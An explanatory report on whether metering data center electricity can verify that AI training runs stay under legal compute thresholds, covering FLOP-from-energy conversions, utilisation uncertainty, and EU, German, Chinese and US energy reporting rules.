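# Data center energy metering as a way to verify limits on AI training compute

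## What are training compute thresholds, and what does a data center's electricity meter record?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law attaches duties to an AI model. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used training compute as a rough proxy for capability, and therefore for risk. It is also a practical measure because developers know roughly how much computation a model will take before they train it. Proposals for international treaties would cap the amount outright. Any such rule requires someone to establish how much computation a developer used, and at present the developer nearly always does this.

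Metering a data center's electricity is a possible way to check whether a training run stays under a compute threshold. Chips draw power when they compute, the power reaches the building through a handful of cables, and engineers have been able to meter electricity accurately for over a century. But thresholds are set in arithmetic operations and meters record kilowatt-hours, so the check depends on how well energy use indicates the number of operations performed.

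### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, which was used for many of the large training runs of 2024, can in theory perform close to 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers.

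For language models there is a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the factor of six in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Running the model forward on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six.

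Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation, which includes the extra computation that long texts require. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only the active ones.

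The other way to calculate the figure is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak FLOP/s, and their utilisation, which is the share of that peak they achieved. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language model training, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster of that size would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, 134 days at 20%, and 45 days at 60%. So an outsider who knew the chips and the dates exactly, but had to guess the utilisation, could be wrong by a factor of three.

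### The thresholds and their status

The EU's AI Act sets the lowest of the main thresholds, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. It may also argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission decides. Non-binding guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help determine whether a model is general-purpose.

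These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, but the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, still gives the same start date for the chapter on general-purpose models.

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the lower figure would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on a report of an internal note. According to the same note, energy reporting had moved down the list. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming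 test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, and that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

The American thresholds are ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Two states have since adopted the same threshold in laws covering model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, places the most requirements on developers with annual revenue over $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes its requirements from January 1, 2027.

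The lapsed federal order also required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each. This threshold matters more for metering than the order's better-known one. It applies to the rate at which a cluster can compute, while the other thresholds apply to the total computation used to train a model.

### Who supplies the figure

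In Europe, the provider calculates a model's training compute. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) let it use any method, as long as it documents its assumptions and the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This allowance is reasonable, since a provider may have to estimate compute before training has finished. But it also means that a provider could, in good faith, report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model trained with more than 10^25.

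The guidelines also specify which operations count, and the total can differ from the number the chips perform. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the operations behind all 100 count, unless the data are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude failed experiments, safety evaluations, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. They also exclude the recomputation of intermediate results to save memory, although the chips perform those operations during the training run. Every included operation counts the same regardless of the precision of its numbers, though low-precision arithmetic uses less electricity.

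A meter records total electricity use without any of these distinctions. The total includes failed experiments, the final run, and any chatbot traffic the same building serves. Even if electricity could be converted perfectly into operations, somebody would still have to subtract the operations that the law leaves out. The operator (the company or state that runs the data center) is best placed to say how many those are, but it may have a reason to exaggerate.

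Regulators now have fairly broad legal powers to check the figure. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers computing resources, training time and "known or estimated" energy consumption, and to hand it over on request. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it has limited staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36.

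The simplest check that Erben and colleagues propose is to ask a provider for two estimates of training compute, one from parameters and tokens and one from hardware, and compare them. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but they treat a gap of more than ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. A provider that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 would be off by a factor of about three, which might raise suspicion but would prove little. A careful cheat would also adjust both sets of inputs until the estimates matched. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's figures with each other cannot detect fraud, because all of them come from the provider. To verify the figures directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

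The study suggests that a regulator could infer hours of hardware use from the energy consumed in training, and compare the result with the declared compute. But the provider also supplies the energy figure in the documentation, which may be an estimate. A provider that misreported its compute would also have to misreport its energy use to match. Most of the case for metering is that readings from a meter the provider does not control would be independent of the provider's own reports.

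Cloud companies are the other possible outside source of evidence about a developer's compute use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms that rent out computing already hold enough billing and technical data to estimate how much computation a customer used, and probably to tell a large training run from other work. This would help when a developer rents from an unrelated company. But several of the leading developers own their data centers or have close ties to the company that does, so the provider's evidence would hardly be independent. The EU would also face a jurisdiction problem, since about three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe.

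### From the grid to the chip

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over some period, in joules or watt-hours. A site that draws a steady 20 megawatts (MW) for a day uses 480 megawatt-hours (MWh). Power corresponds to the rate of computation (FLOP/s) and energy to the total (FLOP). Energy is therefore the relevant measurement for a threshold on training compute, while power is the relevant one for a threshold on cluster size, like the one in the revoked executive order.

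Electricity reaches a large data center at high voltage, often above 100,000 volts. Transformers step it down in stages to a few hundred volts. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries can run the servers for several minutes if the grid fails, while backup generators start. Power distribution units split the supply among rows of equipment, and smaller ones split it again within each rack. Inside the server, a power supply converts alternating current to direct current, and regulators beside the chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Every step loses a little energy as heat, and the cooling system uses additional electricity to remove the heat.

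An engineer can put a meter at almost any of these points, and each one gives a different view.

| Where the meter sits | What it records | What it misses or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Everything the site takes from the grid: servers, cooling, lighting, losses | Misses power from generators on site; cannot separate one tenant or one job from another |
| Output of the backup power system | Mostly servers, storage and network equipment | Includes later distribution losses, and sometimes pumps or fans on the protected supply |
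| Distribution unit for a row | The equipment in that row | Cannot show which machine did what |
| Rack | The servers in one cabinet, sometimes outlet by outlet | Mixes chips with fans, memory and power-supply losses |
| The chip's own sensor | One chip, many times a second | Misses everything else; the operator's software reads it out |

The electricity readings that are easiest to trust are the least detailed. The utility usually owns the meter at the grid connection and bills by it, so an operator that falsified its readings would have to deceive the utility as well as the verifier, the outside party that checks the operator's declarations. But this meter typically logs a reading only every fifteen minutes or so, and it may miss much of the supply at a site with its own gas turbines. A sensor on the chip gives by far the most detailed record, but the operator's own machines produce it,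 so a verifier would need some independent reason to believe it.

What a verifier would most like to isolate is the IT load: the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, without cooling and power-delivery losses. The usual bridge between IT load and the grid meter is a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the facility ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

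A facility that uses 100 MWh, of which 80 reach the IT equipment, has a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Google reported an average of about 1.1 for its data centers in 2021. A verifier can divide the energy on a utility bill by the PUE to get the energy that went into IT equipment. But the PUE generally comes from the operator, and an inflated one makes the computing look smaller than it was. IT load is also an imperfect measure of computing because it includes the energy used by server fans and idle servers.

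### What a meter could be for

Discussions of metering tend to run together three jobs that need quite different instruments.

One use of electricity data is finding computing sites. This depends more on knowing where the large electricity users are than on measuring their use precisely. A hundred thousand H100s at their rated 700 watts draw 70 MW, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers, and few buildings of any kind use that much. The evidence would come from utilities, grid operators and planning files. It could show that a site uses a lot of power, but a verifier would still have to find out whether the site is a data center and whether it holds AI chips or ordinary web servers.

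A verifier can work out the most computation a site could have performed over three months from the energy that reached its IT equipment and a fair idea of which chips it contains. Even a loose upper bound is useful if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, because then no model trained wholly at that site in those months has crossed the European threshold. A bound far above the threshold shows very little about whether a model crossed it, since the site may have used the energy for something else.

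Telling what kind of computation ran is the hardest of the three. Training and answering users' questions both consume energy, and a monthly total cannot separate them. A power trace, which records power draw over time, might separate them, because thousands of chips training one model work in step and their consumption rises and falls together about once a second. A meter that reports every fifteen minutes averages out these swings, so detecting them requires faster instruments, probably closer to the racks.

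The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material, assesses whether a declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what it states about the declared sites is true, and complete if it leaves no site out. Meters at declared data centers, whether they measure totals or traces, can help check correctness, but only the search for sites can help check completeness. Erben and colleagues draw a similar line between under-reported and undeclared training, but they classify training runs rather than sites. The difference matters for metering because an undeclared run in a declared, metered building makes the declaration incorrect, and the meter might detect it, while a run in an undeclared building does not appear on any meter that the verifier reads.

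Iraq is the standard example of how inspections of declared sites can miss a hidden program. Through the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been pursuing a large undeclared enrichment program, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting all along. A hidden data center would be easier to detect in one respect, because it needs tens of megawatts around the clock and, unless it generates its own electricity, a utility already meters and bills for that power.

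## How much computation does a given amount of electricity represent?

A data center full of Nvidia H100s that trains a model at ordinary efficiency performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP for every kilowatt-hour it draws from the grid. At that rate, the American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP correspond to about 84 gigawatt-hours (GWh), roughly what 8,000 American homes use in a year, and the European threshold corresponds to a tenth of that. But the rate depends on which chips the site has, how much power they draw and, above all, how close they run to their peak speed, which outsiders rarely know.

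### From kilowatt-hours to operations

The conversion takes three steps, shown here for a meter reading of 84 GWh. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cooling and power-delivery losses | 84 GWh ÷ PUE of 1.2 | 70 GWh of IT energy |
| Turn energy into chip time | 70 GWh ÷ 1 kW per chip | 70 million chip-hours |
| Turn chip time into operations | 70 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 40% utilisation | 10^26 FLOP |

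The H100 itself is rated at 700 watts. The full kilowatt also includes the chip's share of the power used by the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies.

The peak speed comes from the chip's design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, calculates it by multiplying 132 processing units × 4,096 operations per clock cycle × 1.83 billion cycles per second, which gives 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Reaching 40% of that speed is typical of a well-run large training job. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B.

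### How large a run looks on the meter

A training run at the American threshold would use 84 GWh. A 100 MW site uses that much in 35 days, so the run would account for more than a third of the electricity on its quarterly bill. Large AI clusters have grown past that size, from about 13 MW in 2019 to 280–300 MW for xAI's Colossus in 2025, according to interface's *From Chips to Grids*, a think-tank study of AI data centers in Europe. A 13 MW site would take nine months to use 84 GWh, and a 300 MW site would take 12 days. A 1 GW site would take three and a half days, and the run would account for 1% of its annual energy use. A run at the European threshold would take such a site about eight hours.

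The annual electricity total of a large site therefore shows little beyond its capacity. A gigawatt site has enough energy in a year for about 10^28 FLOP. It could train a hundred models at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or none if its chips were used all year to answer chatbot queries. At a PUE of 1.2, if mild weather cut the year's energy for cooling and power delivery by 6%, the site would save as much electricity as one such training run uses.

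### Checking the method on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40% utilisation, the third step of the conversion gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The count from parameters and tokens is 3.8 × 10^25, and the more detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25, so the hardware estimate is 8% to 16% too high. One likely reason is that utilisation figures cover only the time a cluster is running, while the chip-hours also include failures and restarts. The error is well within the 30% that the European Commission allows.

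This only tests the last step. Testing the whole chain would require a meter reading for the run, but Meta's published energy figures are estimates. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta multiplies chip-hours by the chip's rated power. For this model, that gives about 21.6 GWh, excluding cooling and the rest of the server. A regulator who mistook this figure for a grid meter reading and applied the conversion would get 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. This mistake is realistic because the AI Act's documentation rules accept estimates.

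### What a server actually draws

Many published estimates use the manufacturer's rated power, which is a maximum for designing the electrical supply. Real servers stay well below it. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server was rated at 10.2 kW but drew a median of 7.92 kW, or 0.99 kW per chip, while training a language model with 13 billion parameters. It reached 8.48 kW in a stress test that pushed every component to its limit, and drew 1.86 kW when idle.

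One server in a laboratory might not represent a cluster, so Newkirk and colleagues added power logs from a commercial operator, Sustainable Metal Cloud, with up to 64 servers working together. A model the size of GPT-3 running on 64 servers drew an average of 7.67 kW per server, and none of the nine workloads averaged more than 76% of the servers' rated power. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%. Overestimating power is dangerous for a verifier because it leads to underestimating computation. Dividing the measured energy by 1.28 kW per chip when the true figure is 1 kW makes 10^26 FLOP look like 7.8 × 10^25.

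Server measurements also leave out the network switches and storage that a large cluster needs. According to interface, servers draw roughly 55% to 65% of a frontier cluster's total power at peak. If the true share is 60%, each H100 accounts for about 1.7 kW at the grid connection, compared with 1.2 kW in the worked example, and a 10^26 run takes 117 GWh. The breakdown is approximate, but it suggests the example's 84 GWh is on the low side for a real cluster of H100s.

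Once the chips are busy, power draw is a poor indicator of how fast they are computing. In one of the Brookhaven stress tests, the eight chips only multiplied matrices, which is about as close to peak speed as they get. The server drew a median of 7.97 kW, compared with 7.92 kW for the language model, which almost certainly performed far fewer operations per second. In the statistical model that Newkirk and colleagues fitted, power likewise rises with computation and then levels off. The model predicts power from a known workload with an average error of 11.4%. A verifier must instead estimate computation from power, and where the curve is flat, a small difference in power can correspond to a very large difference in computation.

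### Utilisation is the largest unknown

Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs on a commercial H100 cluster, the largest of which used 5,888 chips. Average utilisation was 25%, and nine of the biggest jobs averaged under 14%. Across a wider set of Nvidia's internal clusters, utilisation was about 20%, below the 35% to 50% that would have been healthy. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained language models on filtered data, reports 56% utilisation on H100s. It also cites 794.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve on matrix multiplication, about 80% of the official peak. Part of the shortfall from the official peak comes from the chip's power limit. When Pedersen and colleagues ran one large multiplication continuously, the chip's power and heat controls held its clock to an average of 1,352 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz.

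Low utilisation wastes energy because a waiting chip still draws power. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice for the same number of passes through the data, changing only the batch size (the number of images the chips process at a time). With small batches, the server drew a quarter less power but took five times as long, so it used 123 kWh instead of 30. A frontier developer would not knowingly run a cluster that badly, but less extreme waste is common. At one Nvidia lab, engineers had left a debugging setting on, and turning it off made a 256-chip job two and a half times as efficient.

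*MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of AI infrastructure, provides only weak evidence that an outsider could calculate utilisation from the hardware and the model's design. Its results are close to the published figures for two large models, at 39% for Llama 3, where Meta reported 38% to 43%, and 43% for PaLM, where Google reported 46%. But the calculations start from assumed efficiencies of 42% and 47%, which largely determine the results.

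Developers can also miscalculate utilisation. The training software for one 288-chip job in Nvidia's sample reported 54%, while counters built into the chips indicated 26%. The software had miscounted the operations in an unusual type of model, inflating the total about threefold. After the correction, the job's utilisation was 18%. The same error would inflate a compute declaration even if the developer had no intent to deceive.

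The word "utilisation" can also cause confusion because engineers use it for several things. The language model at Brookhaven had a "GPU utilisation" of 93%, which roughly means that the chips were busy 93% of the time, not that they reached 93% of peak FLOP/s. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers multiply the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak speed and the "GPU utilisation", but the guidelines don't specify which kind of utilisation to use. A provider that entered the 93% could easily report twice the true compute.

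One of the guidelines' own examples looks wrong for a related reason. It estimates that a language model with one billion parameters used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilisation. At six operations per parameter per token, that would require over 100 trillion tokens, but the largest training set in the same annex has 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included other work.

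### Newer chips and smaller numbers

Each generation of chips does more arithmetic per joule. The A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, peaks at 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s, according to the datasheet figures in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026). That is less than a third of the H100's speed for more than half its rated power. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) counts a server with eight B200s, the H100's successor, as about 18 H100-equivalents with a rating of 14.3 kW. If the server draws 80% of its rated power, each H100-equivalent takes 0.64 kW, and a 10^26 FLOP run needs 54 GWh instead of the 84 GWh it would need on H100s. A verifier can largely remove this uncertainty by finding out which chips the site has from an inspection or purchase records.

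The number format is harder to establish because it is a software setting. Halving the number of bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Because the legal count of operations ignores precision, the same electricity can power nearly twice as many counted operations in 8-bit as in 16-bit. On Nvidia's newer GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured large matrix multiplications running about 1.8 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and 3.4 times as fast in 4-bit.

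Whole training runs may gain much less from smaller number formats. The same engineers monitored a run on 6,144 of these chips for about a month. It mixed 4-, 8- and 16-bit arithmetic, and when the developers switched to 16-bit alone for debugging, the operations per second barely changed. A verifier who had assumed the 4-bit peak speed and a normal utilisation would have greatly overestimated the run's computation. Erben and colleagues still recommend basing estimates on the smallest format when a chip uses several, because they consider overestimating the safer mistake.

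The next table varies one input at a time and shows what each does to the 84 GWh estimate.

| Input | Worked example | Realistic range | Energy for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 20–60% | 56–169 GWh |
| Power per H100, with its share of the server | 1 kW | 0.74–1.06 kW | 62–89 GWh |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1–1.6 | 77–112 GWh |
| Chip model, both in 16-bit | H100 | H100 or B200 | 54–84 GWh |
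| Number format on an H100 | 16-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit | 42–84 GWh |

If the chips and the format are known, utilisation accounts for nearly all of the remaining error. Its range spans a factor of 3, while power and PUE each span less than 1.5. Independent errors partly cancel, so the three together span a factor of about 3.4. (The logarithm of the combined factor is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual logarithms.) A better electricity meter would therefore barely improve the estimate. Chip counters like those in the Nvidia study would help much more, although the operator's own software reads them out. On jobs with at least 768 chips, their readings were within five percentage points of the reported utilisation on average.

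An upper bound on computation has to assume the most efficient case for every input. If a site has B200s that train in 4-bit at 3.4 times their 16-bit speed, with 60% utilisation and a PUE of 1.1, then 10^25 FLOP takes only about 1 GWh, or 110 kW for a year, which is the consumption of nine servers. A year's electricity use alone can therefore rule out the training of a model above the European threshold only at very small sites. These uncertainties exist even when the operator is honest, and an operator that wanted to mislead could push several of them in the same direction.

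### Operations the law counts and operations the chips perform

Even an exact count of a site's operations would not be the total that the law uses, because a legal threshold applies to all the computation used to train one model, wherever and whenever it took place, while a meter covers everything in one building. A developer might pretrain a model at one site for two months, generate synthetic data at a second and fine-tune at a third, and all of that counts. If the provider builds on existing weights or merges several models into one, the European Commission's guidelines also include the computation that produced those weights, which another company may have carried out years earlier at a site that no verifier was monitoring.

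A verifier can estimate how much energy an operator's declared jobs would use and check whether they account for the site's metered total. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar scheme based on chip-hours, in which a data center records its chips' work and shows that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run. Leftover energy is evidence of undeclared computation only if it exceeds the error in converting between energy and computation, and at a gigawatt site that error is many times the size of a 10^26 FLOP run.

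Recomputation adds to the mismatch because the legal count excludes it. In the forward pass, when a model processes training text, each layer produces intermediate results that the chip needs again later to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and calculate them a second time. If the chips repeat the entire forward pass, which is a third of the work in a normal training step, they perform a third more operations than the legal count includes.

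The actual gap depends on how much the developer recomputes. In one run on 256 chips, Pedersen and colleagues found a reported utilisation of 26% and a measured one of 34%, and recomputation explained nearly all of the difference. PaLM's chips ran at 57.8% of peak by operations performed and 46.2% by operations the model required, according to *MLSYSIM*, a gap of 25%. Developers can also choose to recompute only the results that take the most memory for the least arithmetic. For that method, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) gives this approximation:

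operations performed ÷ operations required ≈ 1 + s / 6h

Here s is the length of the training texts in tokens, and h is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. The gap was only about 1% for a trillion-parameter model, but it would be 17% if s equaled h.

A smaller discrepancy comes from padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size, so they fill any incomplete block with zeros and multiply those too. Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 2% to 3% extra operations, and at most about 9%, for large matrices of convenient dimensions.

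A developer might declare 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.33 × 10^25 because they repeated every forward pass. The declaration would be honest, but a verifier would need to see the training code to distinguish it from one that understated the compute by a quarter.

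## What energy data must data centers report today?

Data centers that must report their energy use generally report yearly totals for a whole site. The European Union has collected such totals since 2024, and the United States proposes to start in 2027. Neither requires data centers to report the electricity used to train a particular model. The EU's AI Act requires that figure from the company that provides the model, which may calculate it from the compute it has declared.

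| Scheme | Who reports | Size cutoff | What they report | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data center operators | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | Yearly energy for the site and its IT equipment, plus water, heat and capacity | The European Commission and national authorities; the public gets national and EU totals |
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act | Data center operators | 300 kW connection | Similar yearly figures | The federal government; operators also publish them, apart from trade secrets |
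| US Form EIA-872 (proposed) | Data centers | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Yearly energy use and site characteristics | The statistics agency; the public gets totals |
| PJM large-load registry (eastern US) | Utilities | 50 MW | Which large customers they serve | The grid operator |

### The European database

The first reports under the EU scheme were due on September 15, 2024, and the annual deadline is now May 15, according to *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, from the law firm DLA Piper. *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, from the law firm CMS, explains that the scheme applies both to companies that run data centers for themselves and to those that rent out space or servers. The directive exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. This exemption would be a serious gap in a treaty between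 states, but it matters less for policing commercial developers.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies what data center operators report, including a site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment over the previous calendar year. A verifier with access to both figures could calculate the site's PUE instead of guessing it. Operators also report server capacity, but this is measured with a benchmark for general-purpose servers that does not test AI chips, so it is a poor guide to how much training a site could do.

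The 500 kW cutoff is close to the power a site needs to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a year. 500 kW of H100 servers training all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same power in B200 servers would just about reach 10^25. A very efficient site could pass the threshold with less power, but developers train large models at sites a hundred times bigger. So nearly any building in the EU where a company is likely to train a model above the threshold should appear in the database.

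Whether it appears depends on the operator. The regulation does not require an outside audit of the figures, and the first round of reporting was far from complete. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a study of the scheme, treats the data centers that reported in each country as a sample. Even the compliance rate is hard to establish, because the database contains only the sites that reported and the rate requires a separate count of those that should have. National authorities could get that count from utilities, which know every customer with a connection above 500 kW, but they would still have to work out which of those customers run data centers.

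The Commission and the member states must keep individual reports confidential, and the Commission may publish figures only as totals for a country or for the whole EU, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024). However, the directive itself requires operators to make much of the same information public, except where the law protects trade secrets. An outside researcher could compare a site's reported energy with satellite images or planning documents only if the operator had published its figures.

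In spring 2026, the Commission published a draft regulation that would rate data centers and amend the reporting rules. The European database would issue each site's label automatically. The Irish law firm Philip Lee expects labels from August 2027 and more public information about operators' energy use. That information would help researchers, but an efficiency label adds little to a check on compute. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the proposed label for leaving out the efficiency of the IT equipment. This omission also matters for verification, because the amount of computing per kilowatt-hour is the largest gap in converting energy to operations.

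### Efficiency limits in Germany and China

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, goes further than the EU rules. It covers data centers with a connection of 300 kW or more, and operators report by March 31 each year. They must also run an energy management system that continuously measures the power and energy needs of the site's main components. These measurements stay with the operator, so many German data centers should already hold much finer records than the yearly totals they send to the government. A regulator that wanted better data could request these records without first requiring new instruments.

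The German act also requires a data center that provides services to others to tell each customer how much energy it used on that customer's behalf over the year, a rule few other countries have. If an AI developer rents its computing, this figure would be far more useful to a verifier than the total for a building with dozens of tenants. But the figure goes to the customer, not to an AI regulator. The requirement may also not last, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the act back to what EU law requires.

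The act also limits PUE. Data centers that opened before July 2026 must reach an average of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by 2030, while newer ones have two years to reach 1.2. In China, a national plan from July 2024 set a target of 1.25 or less for new large data centers, and 1.2 in the regions the government has chosen as computing hubs. China's industry ministry also includes data centers in its program of energy inspections, so officials sometimes check the figures on site.

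These limits could help with verification, because an operator that hid computation by underreporting IT energy would raise its reported PUE. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh in a year and has a true PUE of 1.2, so that 83 GWh reach the IT equipment. If it reported a PUE of 1.5, it could conceal almost 17 GWh, enough for about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. Under a limit of 1.3, it could conceal only about 6 GWh without reporting a PUE that breaks the efficiency law. But an operator that struggles to meet the limit has a reason to overreport IT energy, so the reported figures may be wrong in either direction.

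### The American survey

The United States has no comparable database yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* lists private firms as one source of direct or proxy data. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which compiles the federal government's energy statistics, is trying to collect its own. It began in March with voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies in these places and asked each about at least one data center (EIA, 2026).

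On November 27, 2026, EIA proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover every data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW and that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The survey would start in 2027 with data for 2026. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to be reported. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office.

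The notice does not list the questions, but the pilots covered "server metrics" as well as electricity. If the final form included a question about which AI chips a site has, EIA could estimate the site's computing operations from its energy use with much less guesswork.

It is also unclear whether data centers would have to answer. EIA told senators in April that it planned to develop a mandatory survey after the pilots, but the November notice does not say that this survey is mandatory. EIA probably has the power to require answers, because a 1974 law cited in a letter published by Senator Warren's office lets it demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption". The Clean Cloud Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency explicit authority to collect data centers' annual electricity figures, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress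 passes it.

EIA has some reason to be careful. In early 2024, it used an emergency procedure to require cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. The mining company Riot Platforms and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that the survey would impose costs they could not recover and expose confidential business information. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey, and within weeks EIA agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received. This time the agency has run pilots and asked for comments first, which should make the new survey harder to challenge in court.

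Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle to verification than the unanswered questions about the form. EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 law on statistical confidentiality, which allows their use only for statistical purposes, not for regulation or law enforcement. An official who knowingly disclosed a site's answers could go to prison. EIA therefore could not give a site's figures to a regulator enforcing a compute threshold, even if they showed that a developer's declaration was impossible. For a regulator to get this data, Congress would have to change the law or create a separate duty to report.

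### What utilities report

Utilities can supply some of the information that data centers might withhold. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The act requires EIA to revise its Form 861 to cover computing loads, 商傳媒 reports. Utilities report their annual electricity sales and customer numbers on this form, using figures from their own billing meters rather than from the data centers. However, EIA normally publishes the results by utility, not by customer, so the new data may show that a utility serves a lot of computing without showing where.

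BAAJA also gives utilities a financial reason to identify data centers. Before the bill passed, Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) found in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that it would make utilities charge data centers more for transmission and use the money to lower other customers' charges. They estimated that data centers could pay $55 billion, $35 billion more than under the existing rules. To apply the special charge, a utility must decide which of its customers are data centers. But those customers would have a reason to dispute the label, and some might try to pass a data center off as another kind of industrial site.

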